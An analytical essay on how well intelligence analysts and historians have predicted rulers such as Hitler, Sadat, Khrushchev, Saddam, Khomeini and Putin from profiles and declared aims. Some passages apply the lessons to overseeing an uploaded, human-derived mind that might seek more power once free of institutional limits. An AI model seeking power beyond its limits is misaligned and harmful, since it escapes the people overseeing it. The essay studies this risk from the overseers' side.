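Most profilers never meet their subject. *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes how the CIA's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior profiled foreign leaders in the 1970s. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, was the center's founding director. His analysts began with secret reports and everything published about a leader, and sent questions to officers abroad to fill gaps. Their richest material came from interviews with people who had dealt with the leader, because official reports tended to cover the politics and leave out how the man behaved. They studied how a leader wrote as well as what he wrote. When Menachem Begin unexpectedly became Israel's prime minister in 1977, few American officials knew him, but his published memoirs showed him arguing with his Russian jailers over details of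 the Soviet legal code. The analysts kept watching for changes after they finished a profile, and in 1978 they noticed that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was using the word "I" far more often.

Academic psychologists have worked from speeches alone. David Winter scored the inaugural addresses of American presidents for images of power, and found that presidents with high scores were more likely to take the country into war. This pattern across a few dozen presidents can't be used to predict a particular war or its timing.

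Public evidence can't settle how accurate profiles of rulers are, because most stay secret and people hear mainly about the ones that turned out well. Researchers have tested criminal profiling more thoroughly. Brent Snook and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2007 and found that professional profilers and experienced detectives did little or no better than other people at describing an unknown offender. Profiling a ruler is a different task, since the profiler knows who the person is. But Daniel Tsao writes in *Psychiatrists, Professors, Patriots* (2021) that analysts and policymakers doubted the validity of leader profiles throughout Post's career. Post himself granted that most political decisions have several causes, and he thought personality mattered most in loosely structured negotiations between leaders from different cultures.

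### Hitler's end

The most famous profile is *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, which the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote in 1943 for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Langer relied on published sources and on informants who had known Hitler. He called this material "extremely scant and spotty" and filled the gaps from clinical experience with similar people, which he admitted was not entirely satisfactory as science. Much of the report is Freudian guesswork, such as the claim that the huge columns on Hitler's buildings were compensation for impotence. But Langer finished by listing eight ways Hitler's career might end and judging how likely each was.

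| Possible end | Langer's judgement |
|---|---|
| Natural death | Remote, since Hitler's health was fairly good |
| Flight to a neutral country | Extremely unlikely, because it would destroy his legend |
| Death in battle | A real possibility |
| Assassination | Possible, although he was extremely well protected |
| Insanity | Possible, but less so as he grew older |
| Overthrow by the German military | Unlikely, because only he could rouse the troops and the people |
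| Capture | The least likely, given his fear of being vanquished |
| Suicide | The most plausible, since he had often threatened it |

Hitler shot himself on 30 April 1945. The CIA's museum note *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer* credits Langer with predicting that Hitler would kill himself just before the German surrender. Langer did think suicide the most likely end, but he gave no date. The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray (1943) agreed with him, but this adds little because Langer's title page lists Murray as a collaborator. The forecast also didn't need psychoanalysis, since Hitler had often threatened to kill himself, and his companions had had to talk him out of it after his failed putsch in Munich in 1923.

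Langer understood that Hitler wanted above all to avoid humiliation and to be remembered. He was less accurate about the details and the people around Hitler. In July 1944 a group of officers exploded a bomb beside Hitler and tried to take control of Berlin. Langer had thought this sort of revolt rather unlikely. He also pictured Hitler withdrawing to his mountain retreat and staging a dramatic death, but Hitler stayed in a Berlin bunker and died behind a closed door.

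Langer's worst error is a passing remark that if a Jew assassinated Hitler, the complete extermination of the Jews in Germany and the occupied countries would follow. By the end of 1943 the Germans and their helpers had already murdered most of the Jews they would kill in the war. Langer was well aware of the hatred of Jews, but he wrote about their extermination as something that might happen later.

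Langer also had the advantage of writing when Germany was losing and Hitler had few choices left. He argued that Hitler's insecurity had made war inevitable, but the war had begun four years earlier.

### Begin and Sadat at Camp David

In August 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA for a detailed briefing on the personalities of Begin and Sadat, whom he was about to host at Camp David to negotiate peace between Israel and Egypt. Post's centre at the CIA told him that Sadat cared intensely about his place in history, hated detail, and would make tactical concessions if he believed his larger goals were safe. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had often rescued talks that were stuck on technicalities by appealing to those goals. The centre said that Begin wanted precision in everything and was becoming more rigid. The analysts also wrote a paper on the trouble these differences would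 cause when the two men negotiated.

After thirteen days Carter had his agreement, and he told the agency that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. This is good evidence that they described the two leaders accurately, but Post's team had not forecast what Begin or Sadat would sign. In their first study of Begin, they had asked whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could learn to compromise, and had left the question open. The agreement depended on whether he could, because he had to agree to let Israel's parliament vote on removing the Jewish settlements in Sinai.

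The profiles helped Carter know how to approach each man. Before the summit, one senior official had argued that the two should never be in the same room. After some bad early meetings, Carter mostly kept them apart and carried drafts between them.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping far more military equipment to Cuba, where Fidel Castro had established a Communist government. On 19 September the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. The agencies judged that installing medium-range nuclear missiles there would be incompatible with Soviet practice, because it meant accepting much greater risk than Moscow ever had. They thought a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane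 photographed medium-range missile sites on the island.

The drafters were right about the motive, but it could lead sensibly enough to opposite acts. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis for the view that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, greatly feared losing Cuba to an American invasion and that the missiles' strategic value was secondary. The Americans reasoned that someone who wanted to protect Castro would avoid provoking the invasion he feared, while Khrushchev reasoned that the Americans wouldn't dare to invade once the missiles were working.

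In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent defended the estimate, which his own office had produced. An internal inquiry had found that only eight of more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground pointed to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have given an analyst pause, but none of those arrived before 19 September. Lacking direct evidence, his staff had relied on how cautious Moscow had been in earlier crises. He rejected the safer course of always predicting the worst, because readers would either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. When Khrushchev backed down two weeks after the photographs, Kent felt partly vindicated, since his staff had understood American resolve better than Khrushchev did. That was true, but their job was to predict what Khrushchev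 would do.

Smith's main objection is that Kent's staff assumed Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and apparently never examined that assumption. He doubts that checking it would necessarily have changed the forecast, though it might have persuaded them to hedge. John McCone, the director of the CIA, did better, saying as early as August that the Soviets would risk sending missiles. He inferred their purpose from the equipment he could see, because he knew of no reason to ring Cuba with anti-aircraft weapons unless there was something to hide.

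Kent also described another intelligence service that hired former Communists to play the part of the Kremlin. They produced faultless Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. Their expert knowledge of Communists didn't help them predict the Soviet leaders.

Even so, Kent thought that predicting foreign leaders was usually not difficult, and that his colleagues had done it correctly hundreds of times. He wrote that it works when the leader is sane, has to discuss the decision with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. Only sanity concerns the leader's character. The other conditions depend heavily on the people and institutions around him, which limit what he can choose. If Kent is right, rulers are predictable largely because of these limits, and a human-derived mind that had escaped such limits would be much less predictable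 even if its motives stayed the same.

### Stalin and the German attack

Unlike Kent, who had too little evidence, Joseph Stalin had plenty in the spring of 1941 and still refused to believe that Germany was about to invade. The historian Barton Whaley counted 84 warnings that reached the Soviet government before the attack on 22 June. Five days before the attack, Stalin's security chief sent him a report in which an agent in the German air ministry said that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the agent a disinformer.

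Stalin understood Hitler's motive. Hitler had written openly of taking land in the east, and Stalin had been rearming for a war he expected sooner or later. But he believed Hitler would finish with Britain first, because fighting on two fronts had ruined Germany in the First World War. He also expected Germany to make demands before it attacked. German officials encouraged both mistakes by claiming that the troops in Poland were part of preparations against Britain and by spreading rumours of an ultimatum. Hitler, however, thought the Soviet Union would collapse within months, so a second front hardly worried him. In December 1940 he had ordered his forces to be ready to crush the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over.

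Stalin was wrong about the date and about what Hitler believed. His own best-known vice, suspicion, made these errors worse. He suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, so he took a warning from Winston Churchill as a reason to doubt the danger.

### Saddam Hussein, twice

By 1990 observers knew that the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein was ambitious, deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran, and furious with Kuwait, which wanted its loans repaid and was helping to keep oil prices low. But the previous autumn American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was too exhausted to attack a neighbour soon. When Saddam massed troops on the Kuwaiti border in July, Arab leaders assured Washington that he was only bargaining, and many of the analysts who did expect an attack thought he would take only an oilfield and a couple of islands. On 2 August he seized all of Kuwait.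 Observers had recognised his greed and ambition but badly underestimated how much he would risk.

Post, who had left the CIA, became a prominent interpreter of Saddam during the crisis. According to an obituary by the journalist Sydney Trent, he warned against calling Saddam a madman because the label might mislead politicians into thinking he was unpredictable. In December 1990 Post told Congress that Saddam had reversed course before and might withdraw from Kuwait if he saw no other way to stay in power. Saddam didn't withdraw before the American-led attack, and he stayed in power for another twelve years. Washington had also misjudged his hold on power. A former official recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that after the war there was an unspoken belief that popular anger would soon bring the regime down.

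Before the 2003 invasion, American officials were right that Saddam prized chemical and biological weapons, but they wrongly inferred that he still had them. He believed the weapons had saved him from defeat by Iran and later deterred the United States from marching on Baghdad, according to The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam*. After inspectors caught his government lying in the 1990s, however, he had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret and without records, as War on the Rocks recounts. He also wanted to end the sanctions that the United Nations had imposed because of the weapons, and observers who focused on his desire to have them misread what he did to get the sanctions lifted.

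Both sides were also badly informed. The Americans lost nearly all independent knowledge of Iraq's programmes when the inspectors left in 1998, and analysts filled the gap from Saddam's past behaviour. Baghdad assumed that a superpower must already know the weapons were gone. Saddam also had good reason to distrust Washington after the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s, in which the United States secretly sold arms to Iran, his enemy. In *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search for the weapons, and Stephen Dyson treat all this as a single process in which each side's image of the other was both a cause and an effect of its mistakes. The political scientist James Pfiffner puts more of the blame on policymakers in Washington, who had already committed themselves to removing Saddam and who pressured or bypassed analysts whose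 findings didn't fit.

### What observers look at

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she read more than 30,000 documents on how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union and how British officials judged Nazi Germany. According to one theory, observers should pay most attention to actions that a state only pretending to have peaceful aims would be less willing to take, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. According to another, they should watch the size of the adversary's forces.

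She found that leaders relied heavily on what they already believed and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other leader. Intelligence services relied on the other side's weapons, which they had experience counting. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. In contrast, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988, largely through meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates of Soviet aims until mid-1989.

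Yarhi-Milo did not set out to judge who was right, but Chamberlain's meetings plainly misled him, and Reagan's were a better guide than his agencies' reports. People detect lies poorly, so neither man could have known at the time whether his meetings were misleading him. Weapons counts don't depend on anyone's sincerity, but the agencies couldn't have learned from them that the Soviet leader had changed his aims.

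### Keeping score

Famous cases are a biased sample because historians remember surprises. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a fairer sample. He asked 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, gathered more than 80,000 estimates, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Questions typically had three possible answers, such as stay the same, increase or decrease. The average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three the same odds, and simple rules such as projecting the recent trend did better. Specialists in a country barely outperformed well-read outsiders. When experts said something could not happen, it happened about 15% of the time.

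Experts' accuracy had more to do with how they thought than with what they knew. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. The hedgehogs applied one favourite explanation to everything, and they forecast worse than the foxes. Predicting a ruler from a single vice is hedgehog reasoning. However, most of Tetlock's questions concerned things like elections, borders or economic growth, so they test knowledge of a leader's motive only indirectly.

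Later results are more favorable to forecasters. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts distinguished well between what would and wouldn't happen, and were if anything too cautious. Kent's claim about his hundreds of correct estimates is therefore believable. But intelligence reports contain many easy forecasts, and the analysts did better on those than on hard ones. Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence community. The best 2% stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year. They tended to start from how often similar events occur and revise their estimates frequently. Most of their questions were due to be settled within months.

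Much of what happened in 1962 happened again when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American officials publicly predicted the invasion, using detailed intelligence about Russian plans and troops. French intelligence services didn't expect it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that they had thought conquest would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Although American officials knew the plan, they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

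### How far a motive narrows the field

Knowing someone's true motive may not help predict what they will do. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds of an act after learning a motive equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more common the motive is among people who commit the act than among people who don't. A motive that is equally common in both groups therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

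Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst in September 1962 put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learned for certain that Khrushchev wanted to protect Castro. If rulers with that aim send missiles no more often than other rulers, the multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The multiplier would be larger for Hitler's suicide, because a horror of humiliation is much more common in leaders who kill themselves than in those who surrender. If it is five times as common, even odds of suicide become 5 to 1, or about 83%.

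Knowing a ruler's motive therefore helps most in predicting his actions when he is cornered and his remaining options differ in the way he cares about. Langer could say with some confidence that Hitler would not surrender or flee. When a ruler still has room to manoeuvre, many acts could serve his aims, and his choice depends largely on how he expects others to react. Khrushchev misjudged Kennedy, Hitler misjudged the Soviet Union, and Saddam misjudged how the world would respond to the seizure of Kuwait, so an observer had to predict their errors as well as their aims.

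Kent did not know whether Khrushchev ever read the reports of his own ambassador in Washington. The overseers of an uploaded person, by contrast, could record everything that reached the upload. This would remove most doubt about what information it had, but not about what it would conclude or how much it would risk.

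## Why did tyrants who announced their aims go unchecked?

Kent's analysts had to infer what Khrushchev wanted, but some rulers have published their aims years before they had the power to pursue them. Hitler, Iran's revolutionary leader Ruhollah Khomeini and Putin each put a good deal in writing, yet each then surprised many of the people with the most at stake. These cases should have been the best ones for the view that people can guard against a danger they understand.

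### Hitler and the men who appointed him

In *Mein Kampf* (1924), which he began in prison, Hitler called on Germans to stop expanding south and west and "turn our gaze toward the land in the east", meaning chiefly Russia. He wanted the German sword to win soil for the German plough, in a passage that prosecutors quoted at Nuremberg and the French history website PHDN reproduces. He described Jews as parasites on other nations, though he laid out no plan to exterminate them. The book sold more than 200,000 copies before he took office. In 1930, as a witness at the trial of three army officers, he swore that his party would take power only by legal means, and added that heads would roll once it had.

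The conservatives around Germany's president, Paul von Hindenburg, represented landowners and industrialists and were losing popular support as the depression went on, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Hitler in Power*. Hindenburg's chief of staff, Otto Meissner, testified in an affidavit in German History in Documents and Images' *Weimar Germany, 1918/19–1933* that one of these conservatives, Franz von Papen, who was chancellor for part of 1932, had wanted to fight the Nazis but could not get the army's support. Army planners doubted that their troops could put down simultaneous Nazi and Communist uprisings while also guarding the Polish border.

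Papen then tried the opposite course. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at the house of a Cologne banker, Kurt von Schröder, whose account is also in German History in Documents and Images. Papen suggested that conservatives and Nazis govern together, with himself and Hitler as joint leaders if possible. Journalists soon learned of the meeting, and TIME's *Hitler Into Chancellor* referred to a "Papen-Hitler Plot".

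Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January, with Papen as his deputy. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. Papen boasted that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he'll squeak", according to German History in Documents and Images. *Adolf Hitler is named chancellor of Germany* recounts an understanding that Papen and other non-Nazis would contain Hitler's more brutal tendencies. Since the men who made this bargain planned to contain those tendencies, they must have known about them.

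The conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 overestimated their own power. Hermann Göring, one of the two Nazi ministers in Hitler's cabinet, also took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, which gave him control of the police in a state where about three in five Germans lived. After a fire in the parliament building in February, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. In March parliament gave the cabinet power to make laws by itself, and by July the Nazis were the only legal party. In the summer of 1934 Hitler's men murdered two of the closest aides of Franz von Papen, the conservative vice-chancellor.

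The hope of using Hitler explains much of this, but Papen's circle also shared his announced aims of rearming Germany and ending parliamentary government. People who want some of what a leader threatens to do are slower to fear the rest. Schröder and Meissner described the bargain after Germany's defeat, when anyone involved had good reason to claim he had been deceived rather than complicit. Their accounts may therefore exaggerate how far the conservatives thought they were restraining Hitler and understate how much they wanted what he offered.

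Foreign governments had the warning too. In April 1933 the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, sent London a long summary of *Mein Kampf* and cautioned against hoping that office would make Hitler more moderate. Ministers had his summary, but Britain was poorly armed, its voters dreaded another war, and many of them thought the 1919 peace terms had been unfair to Germany. Acting early would have meant accepting definite losses to prevent something that might never happen, and British governments kept looking for a settlement until after the Munich agreement of 1938.

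### A programme or an opportunist?

Historians have disagreed about how much a careful reader could have learned from *Mein Kampf*. In a 1960 essay, the Oxford historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that Hitler's war aims stayed the same from the book until his death, with the conquest of Russia at their centre. Jasper notes in *Über die Ursachen des Zweiten Weltkrieges* (1962) that the historian Hans Herzfeld accepted the basic thesis with reservations.

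A. J. P. Taylor, also at Oxford, took almost the opposite view in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). According to Times Higher Education's summary, he thought Hitler wanted to expand, as earlier German leaders had, but was an opportunist without a worked-out plan, much like the nineteenth-century chancellor Otto von Bismarck. Taylor regarded *Mein Kampf* as little more than daydreaming. Pires's *Post Taylor* quotes his complaint that people "regard Hitler as wicked; and then find proofs of his wickedness" in evidence they would not use against anyone else.

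Trevor-Roper wrote that Taylor's book would do "harm, perhaps irreparable harm" to Taylor's reputation. Sandbrook, in *Country House Don*, considers his critique the fiercest attack on the book. Taylor replied with a list of passages that he accused Trevor-Roper of misquoting. Robertson, Williams and colleagues reprinted the whole exchange in *The Origins Of The Second World War*, along with an essay by Tim Mason, who objected that Taylor had relied on diplomatic papers and so left out what was distinctive about Nazism. Few historians accepted all of Taylor's argument. But some of Trevor-Roper's evidence came from conversations published by Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official, and historians have since largely discredited them.

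Trevor-Roper was right that Hitler's ultimate aim could be found in *Mein Kampf*, and Taylor was right that nobody could have worked out from it which country he would attack next, or when. The book recommended an alliance with Britain and Italy against France, but in 1939 Hitler signed a pact with the Soviet Union and went to war with Britain. A reader in 1933 who took the book as a timetable would have made bad forecasts. Dismissing it would have been a bigger mistake, because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 to take the land he had described.

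### Khomeini's lectures

Khomeini, a senior cleric whom the shah had exiled from Iran, gave thirteen lectures to seminary students in the Iraqi city of Najaf between 21 January and 8 February 1970. Iranian students taped the lectures and circulated the recordings in Iran and abroad, and a transcript later became the book *Islamic Government* (Khomeini, 2004). He argued that since God's law governs society, the ruler should be an expert in that law, as Milestone Documents' *Islamic Government* explains. He taught that religious scholars had a duty to establish such a state.

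In 1978 millions of Iranians protested against the shah, and Khomeini, who moved to France that October, became their leader. Many of the politicians who worked with him wanted an elected government. They included Karim Sanjabi of the secular National Front, the economist Abolhassan Banisadr, and Mehdi Bazargan, a devout engineer with liberal views who became the first prime minister after the shah fell.

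These allies had several reasons to discount the lectures. The shah's police had banned the book, so more people had heard of it than had read it. According to *Islamic Government (The Book)*, the lectures offer no detailed plan for running a state, and Khomeini aimed them at students of religion. Most senior Shia clerics at the time rejected the idea that jurists should rule, so someone who knew the clergy well might reasonably have thought that Khomeini's colleagues would stop him. His newer statements, made in France, were also more reassuring than the lectures. He told foreign journalists that he wanted no office and that clerics would guide the government without running it.

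The first draft of the new constitution, published in June 1979, gave no jurist supreme power. Khomeini approved it with minor changes and was ready to put it straight to a referendum. Liberals and secular politicians insisted that an elected assembly examine it first. Clerics won most of the seats and wrote the rule of the jurist into the constitution. Bazargan resigned that November. Banisadr became president in 1980, lost the office the next year and fled. Long afterwards, he said that Khomeini had betrayed the promises he made in France.

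Khomeini's allies hoped to use him, much as Papen had hoped to use Hitler. They needed his following to remove the shah and expected professional politicians to run the country afterwards. Disbelief mattered more in Iran than in Germany, because the allies doubted that clerics could run a modern state. Warnings about Khomeini also came largely from the shah's government, which few of its opponents trusted. According to Milestone Documents, the Iranian embassy in Baghdad had tried to stop earlier versions of the lectures from circulating, but opponents of the shah saw that as a point in the lectures' favor.

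Suurland (2012), in *Secular totalitarian and islamist legal-political philosophy*, writes that Khomeini's lectures laid the foundations for both the revolution and the republic that followed. This is convincing for the republic, whose constitution put the idea into law, but most people who marched in 1978 had never read the lectures. Khomeini was also ready to accept the June draft, so it is uncertain whether he was hiding a fixed plan or took an opportunity his opponents gave him.

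### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that Ukraine can be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. He ended by saying that Ukraine's citizens would decide what their country became. In December his government published two draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from joining NATO and made the alliance remove the forces it had stationed in eastern Europe since 1997. Observers could see from these texts that he wanted control over Ukraine. But he didn't say he would invade, and Russian officials denied it until the invasion began.

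American and British officials predicted the invasion because they had other evidence. The Americans had intelligence on Russia's plans by October 2021. Satellite pictures showed Russia gathering units that an army needs only for sustained fighting, and in the last weeks Russia moved blood supplies towards the border. Washington sent the CIA director to Moscow with a warning, shared much of its intelligence with allies, and made some of it public, hoping to discredit any pretext for war before Putin could use it.

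Most outside experts thought a full Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a study by researchers who had thought so themselves, surveys these forecasts and finds that most expected Putin to be deterred by the prospect of a long war, isolation, heavy sanctions and a weaker hold on power. Like the French intelligence services, these experts judged the consequences correctly but underestimated how much risk Putin would accept, even though his military operations had been growing steadily riskier since 2008. They also underestimated how badly informed he was by subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. Earlier sanctions had largely spared Russian oil and gas, and his government seems to have expected similar treatment, since it left large reserves in Western institutions, which promptly froze them.

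Ivan Timofeev, who runs a foreign policy institute in Moscow, was one of the experts who had set out the costs of a war with Ukraine and doubted it would come. In The Moscow Times' *Why experts believed an armed conflict with Ukraine would never happen* (2022), he recalls that people laughed off the warnings as propaganda by Russophobes. American intelligence also had less credibility because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The possible attack dates it named in January and February 2022 passed without an attack. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the London defence institute RUSI, mentions that critics compared the officials to the boy who cried wolf.

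France's military intelligence service changed its mind the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told his American counterpart that there would be no invasion, and was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion started.

Ukraine had the most to lose, but its government was among the doubters. Three days before the attack, its defence minister said that none was imminent, according to War on the Rocks. An intelligence adviser close to President Volodymyr Zelensky believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. But Zelensky also had other reasons to play down the danger. In January he asked the Americans to calm their public statements because the alarm was frightening investors and, on one estimate, had already cost the country over 15 billion dollars. He also feared that people would flee and leave Ukraine weaker if the attack came.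 The commander of the armed forces wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. Ukrainian planners expected the main assault in the east, where fighting had gone on since 2014, so Russian troops heavily outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv.

The governments that believed the warning could not do much to stop the war. President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin was apparently prepared to accept sanctions, or expected mild ones. But the warning led to useful preparation. Britain sent anti-tank missiles in January, and Western governments drew up sanctions in advance. In a study for the US Army War College, Gurantz (2024) argues that the published intelligence, along with diplomacy and military restraint, helped fix the blame on Russia and win support for Ukraine.

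The United States secretly withdrew some of its intelligence staff and contractors from Ukraine because it mistakenly believed Kyiv would soon fall, The Intercept (2022) reported. Critics have since argued that Western governments would have sent more weapons, and sooner, if they had judged the two armies better.

### The radicals nobody remembers

Studying only tyrants who did what they announced makes such announcements seem more reliable than they are. In the 1930s, Oswald Mosley said he meant to replace Britain's parliamentary system with a fascist one, but his party never won a seat in Parliament. Menachem Begin had commanded an armed underground group and talked of retiring to a settlement in Sinai, but he later signed a treaty that returned Sinai to Egypt. A government that treated either man as another Hitler would have been wrong. Few people now remember the warnings about them,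 because what was feared never happened.

Hindsight distorts the warnings people do remember. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely four possible outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Readers told that the British had won gave it 57%. The Spectator's *The Ride to the Abyss* (1961), a review of Taylor's book, quotes the historian F. W. Maitland on how hard it is to remember that events now long past were once in the future. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, and it lost two million votes in November 1932, two months before he became chancellor. Someone reading *Mein Kampf* on either date could have understood it perfectly and still had good reason to think Hitler would never govern.

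The same problem affects judgements of the experts who doubted that Putin would invade. According to *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, evidence of his taste for risk was scarce before 2022, though it looks obvious now. Acts such as assassinations abroad, it argues, could equally have been the work of someone who calculated carefully and expected to get away with them.

### How often parties do what they declare

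A fair test would include every politician who announced such an aim, even those who failed. Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024), in *Walking the Talk*, come close for one sort of aim, contempt for democratic rules. They used ratings by 665 country experts of parties in 169 countries between 1970 and 2019. For the period before each election, the experts judged how committed each party's leaders were to free elections, whether they demonised opponents or encouraged violence, and whether they would override minority rights. Medzihorsky and Lindberg combined these ratings into an index and called parties above a certain score anti-pluralist. They then checked, for 771 elections in democracies, whether the country was becoming substantially less democratic a year later.

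| Party leading the government after the election | Elections | Democracy in decline a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist | 193 | 56 (29%) |
| Pluralist | 578 | 36 (6%) |

Parties' declared attitudes were a warning. Anti-pluralist rhetoric was three times as common among parties under which democracy declined as among the others, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds of a decline. Given a random case of decline and a random case of stability, an index of this rhetoric alone ranks the two correctly 79% of the time, against 66% for a measure of populism. The most informative part of the index was a party's attitude to free elections and to violence. Insults were a weaker sign, which is unsurprising given that Britain's Conservatives scored 0.87 out of 1 for demonising opponents in 2019.

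Still, 71% of the anti-pluralist victories were not followed by a decline within the year, and 39% of the declines happened under parties that had given little warning. When Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party came to power in Turkey in 2002, he promised a freer press and more independent courts, and his party scored as pluralist at the time. Official documents did not help identify anti-pluralist parties, which routinely praise democracy in them. In 2017 the manifesto of Germany's far-right AfD scored over five times as high as the centre-right CDU's for favourable mentions of democracy.

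The experts rated elections going back decades, so some may have remembered a party's speeches as more threatening because they knew what it did in office, which would make the warning look better than it was. Some of the governments were also defending power they already held and may have begun the damage before the election. The figures may also understate the warning, because they cover only one year and count a party that waited until its third year as harmless. But the results were much the same when Medzihorsky and Lindberg looked two and three years ahead.

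Some leaders in the 71% may have wanted to do harm and been unable to. Silvio Berlusconi's party scored 0.72 in 2001, higher than the American Republicans in 2016, but Italy's courts and other institutions survived his governments more or less intact. Consistent with this, a 2017 study by Robert Thomson and colleagues of over 20,000 election pledges in twelve countries found that parties governing alone kept more of their pledges than parties that shared power. The 29% therefore comes from leaders whom courts, rivals and voters could still obstruct. A declared aim would probably be a stronger warning if it came from a mind that nobody could obstruct.

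### Were the aims legible?

Hitler published his wish for land in the east, Khomeini his belief that jurists should rule, and Putin his claim on Ukraine, and each man acted on what he had published. Readers could understand these aims without any special theory of personality. But each man also reassured people. Hitler promised to act legally, Khomeini promised to stay out of office, and Putin's officials denied any plan to attack.

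One possible rule is to trust what a leader tells his followers over what he tells outsiders he needs to win over. It would have worked for Khomeini, whose lectures to seminarians were a better guide to his aims than his later interviews with foreign journalists. But leaders also want to please their followers, and Medzihorsky and Lindberg acknowledge that some parties exaggerate their hostility to democracy when the public mood favours it. Methods and timing were much harder to foresee than aims. The people who predicted Putin's correctly in 2022 had learned of his preparations, while most of those who reasoned from his interests got them wrong.

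### Did legibility produce action?

Tyrants who announced their aims were seldom stopped, and disbelief was only one reason. Papen believed that Hitler was dangerous but thought he could profit from him. British ministers in the 1930s had Rumbold's summary of Mein Kampf but did not want the burden of an early confrontation. In 2022 the Americans fully believed the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine but were unwilling to fight a nuclear power over it. Understanding the tyrant's character better would not have changed any of these decisions much.

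Even a reliable warning is worth acting on only if the expected benefit outweighs the downsides. Suppose that a declared danger is real 29% of the time, and that an early check would stop it half of the time. The check would then prevent the harm in about 15% of cases (0.29 × 0.5), so it is worth making only if the harm would be at least about seven times as bad as the check's downsides. A world war is easily that bad, but the people who decide may not be the ones who suffer. If Papen had refused Hitler, he would have lost his way back into government, while most of the harm from accepting Hitler fell on people who had no say. A company that owned a profitable upload would be in much the same position if the upload began to talk about what it would do with more power.

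## Is human ambition ever satisfied?

When Rumbold warned London in 1933 against hoping that office would make Hitler more moderate, he assumed that gaining power does not satisfy the desire for it. Many desires can be satisfied. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner doesn't want another. If ambition works like hunger, a powerful human-derived mind might take a comfortable share of the world and leave the rest alone. If it doesn't, familiarity with ambition mainly helps observers predict that such a mind would keep seeking more.

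### Aristotle and Hobbes

Phaleas of Chalcedon, a Greek political thinker, proposed preventing civil strife by giving all citizens equal property. Aristotle, in *Politics*, thought this would help a little, but expected able men to resent being equal to everyone else. He remarked that nobody becomes a tyrant to escape the cold. He also wrote that "it is the nature of our desires to be boundless," and pointed out that a small payment of two obols contents people only until they are used to it, after which they keep asking for more.

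Aristotle thought the desire for wealth could have a limit. A household can use only so much, and someone who wants money in order to live well has a reason to stop once he has enough. People who pile up money endlessly are "intent upon living, but not upon living well". His remedy was to teach people of good character not to want more, and to prevent everyone else from getting more. This is mildly encouraging for anyone choosing a person to emulate, since it suggests that some candidates' desires have a limit.

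Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought people in general have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He attributed this to insecurity rather than greed. Even a man who expects no greater pleasure than he already has, and could live with moderate power, can't be sure of keeping what he has unless he gets more. Hobbes observed that even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Once they feel safe, some want the fame of a new conquest, while others want ease or praise for some skill.

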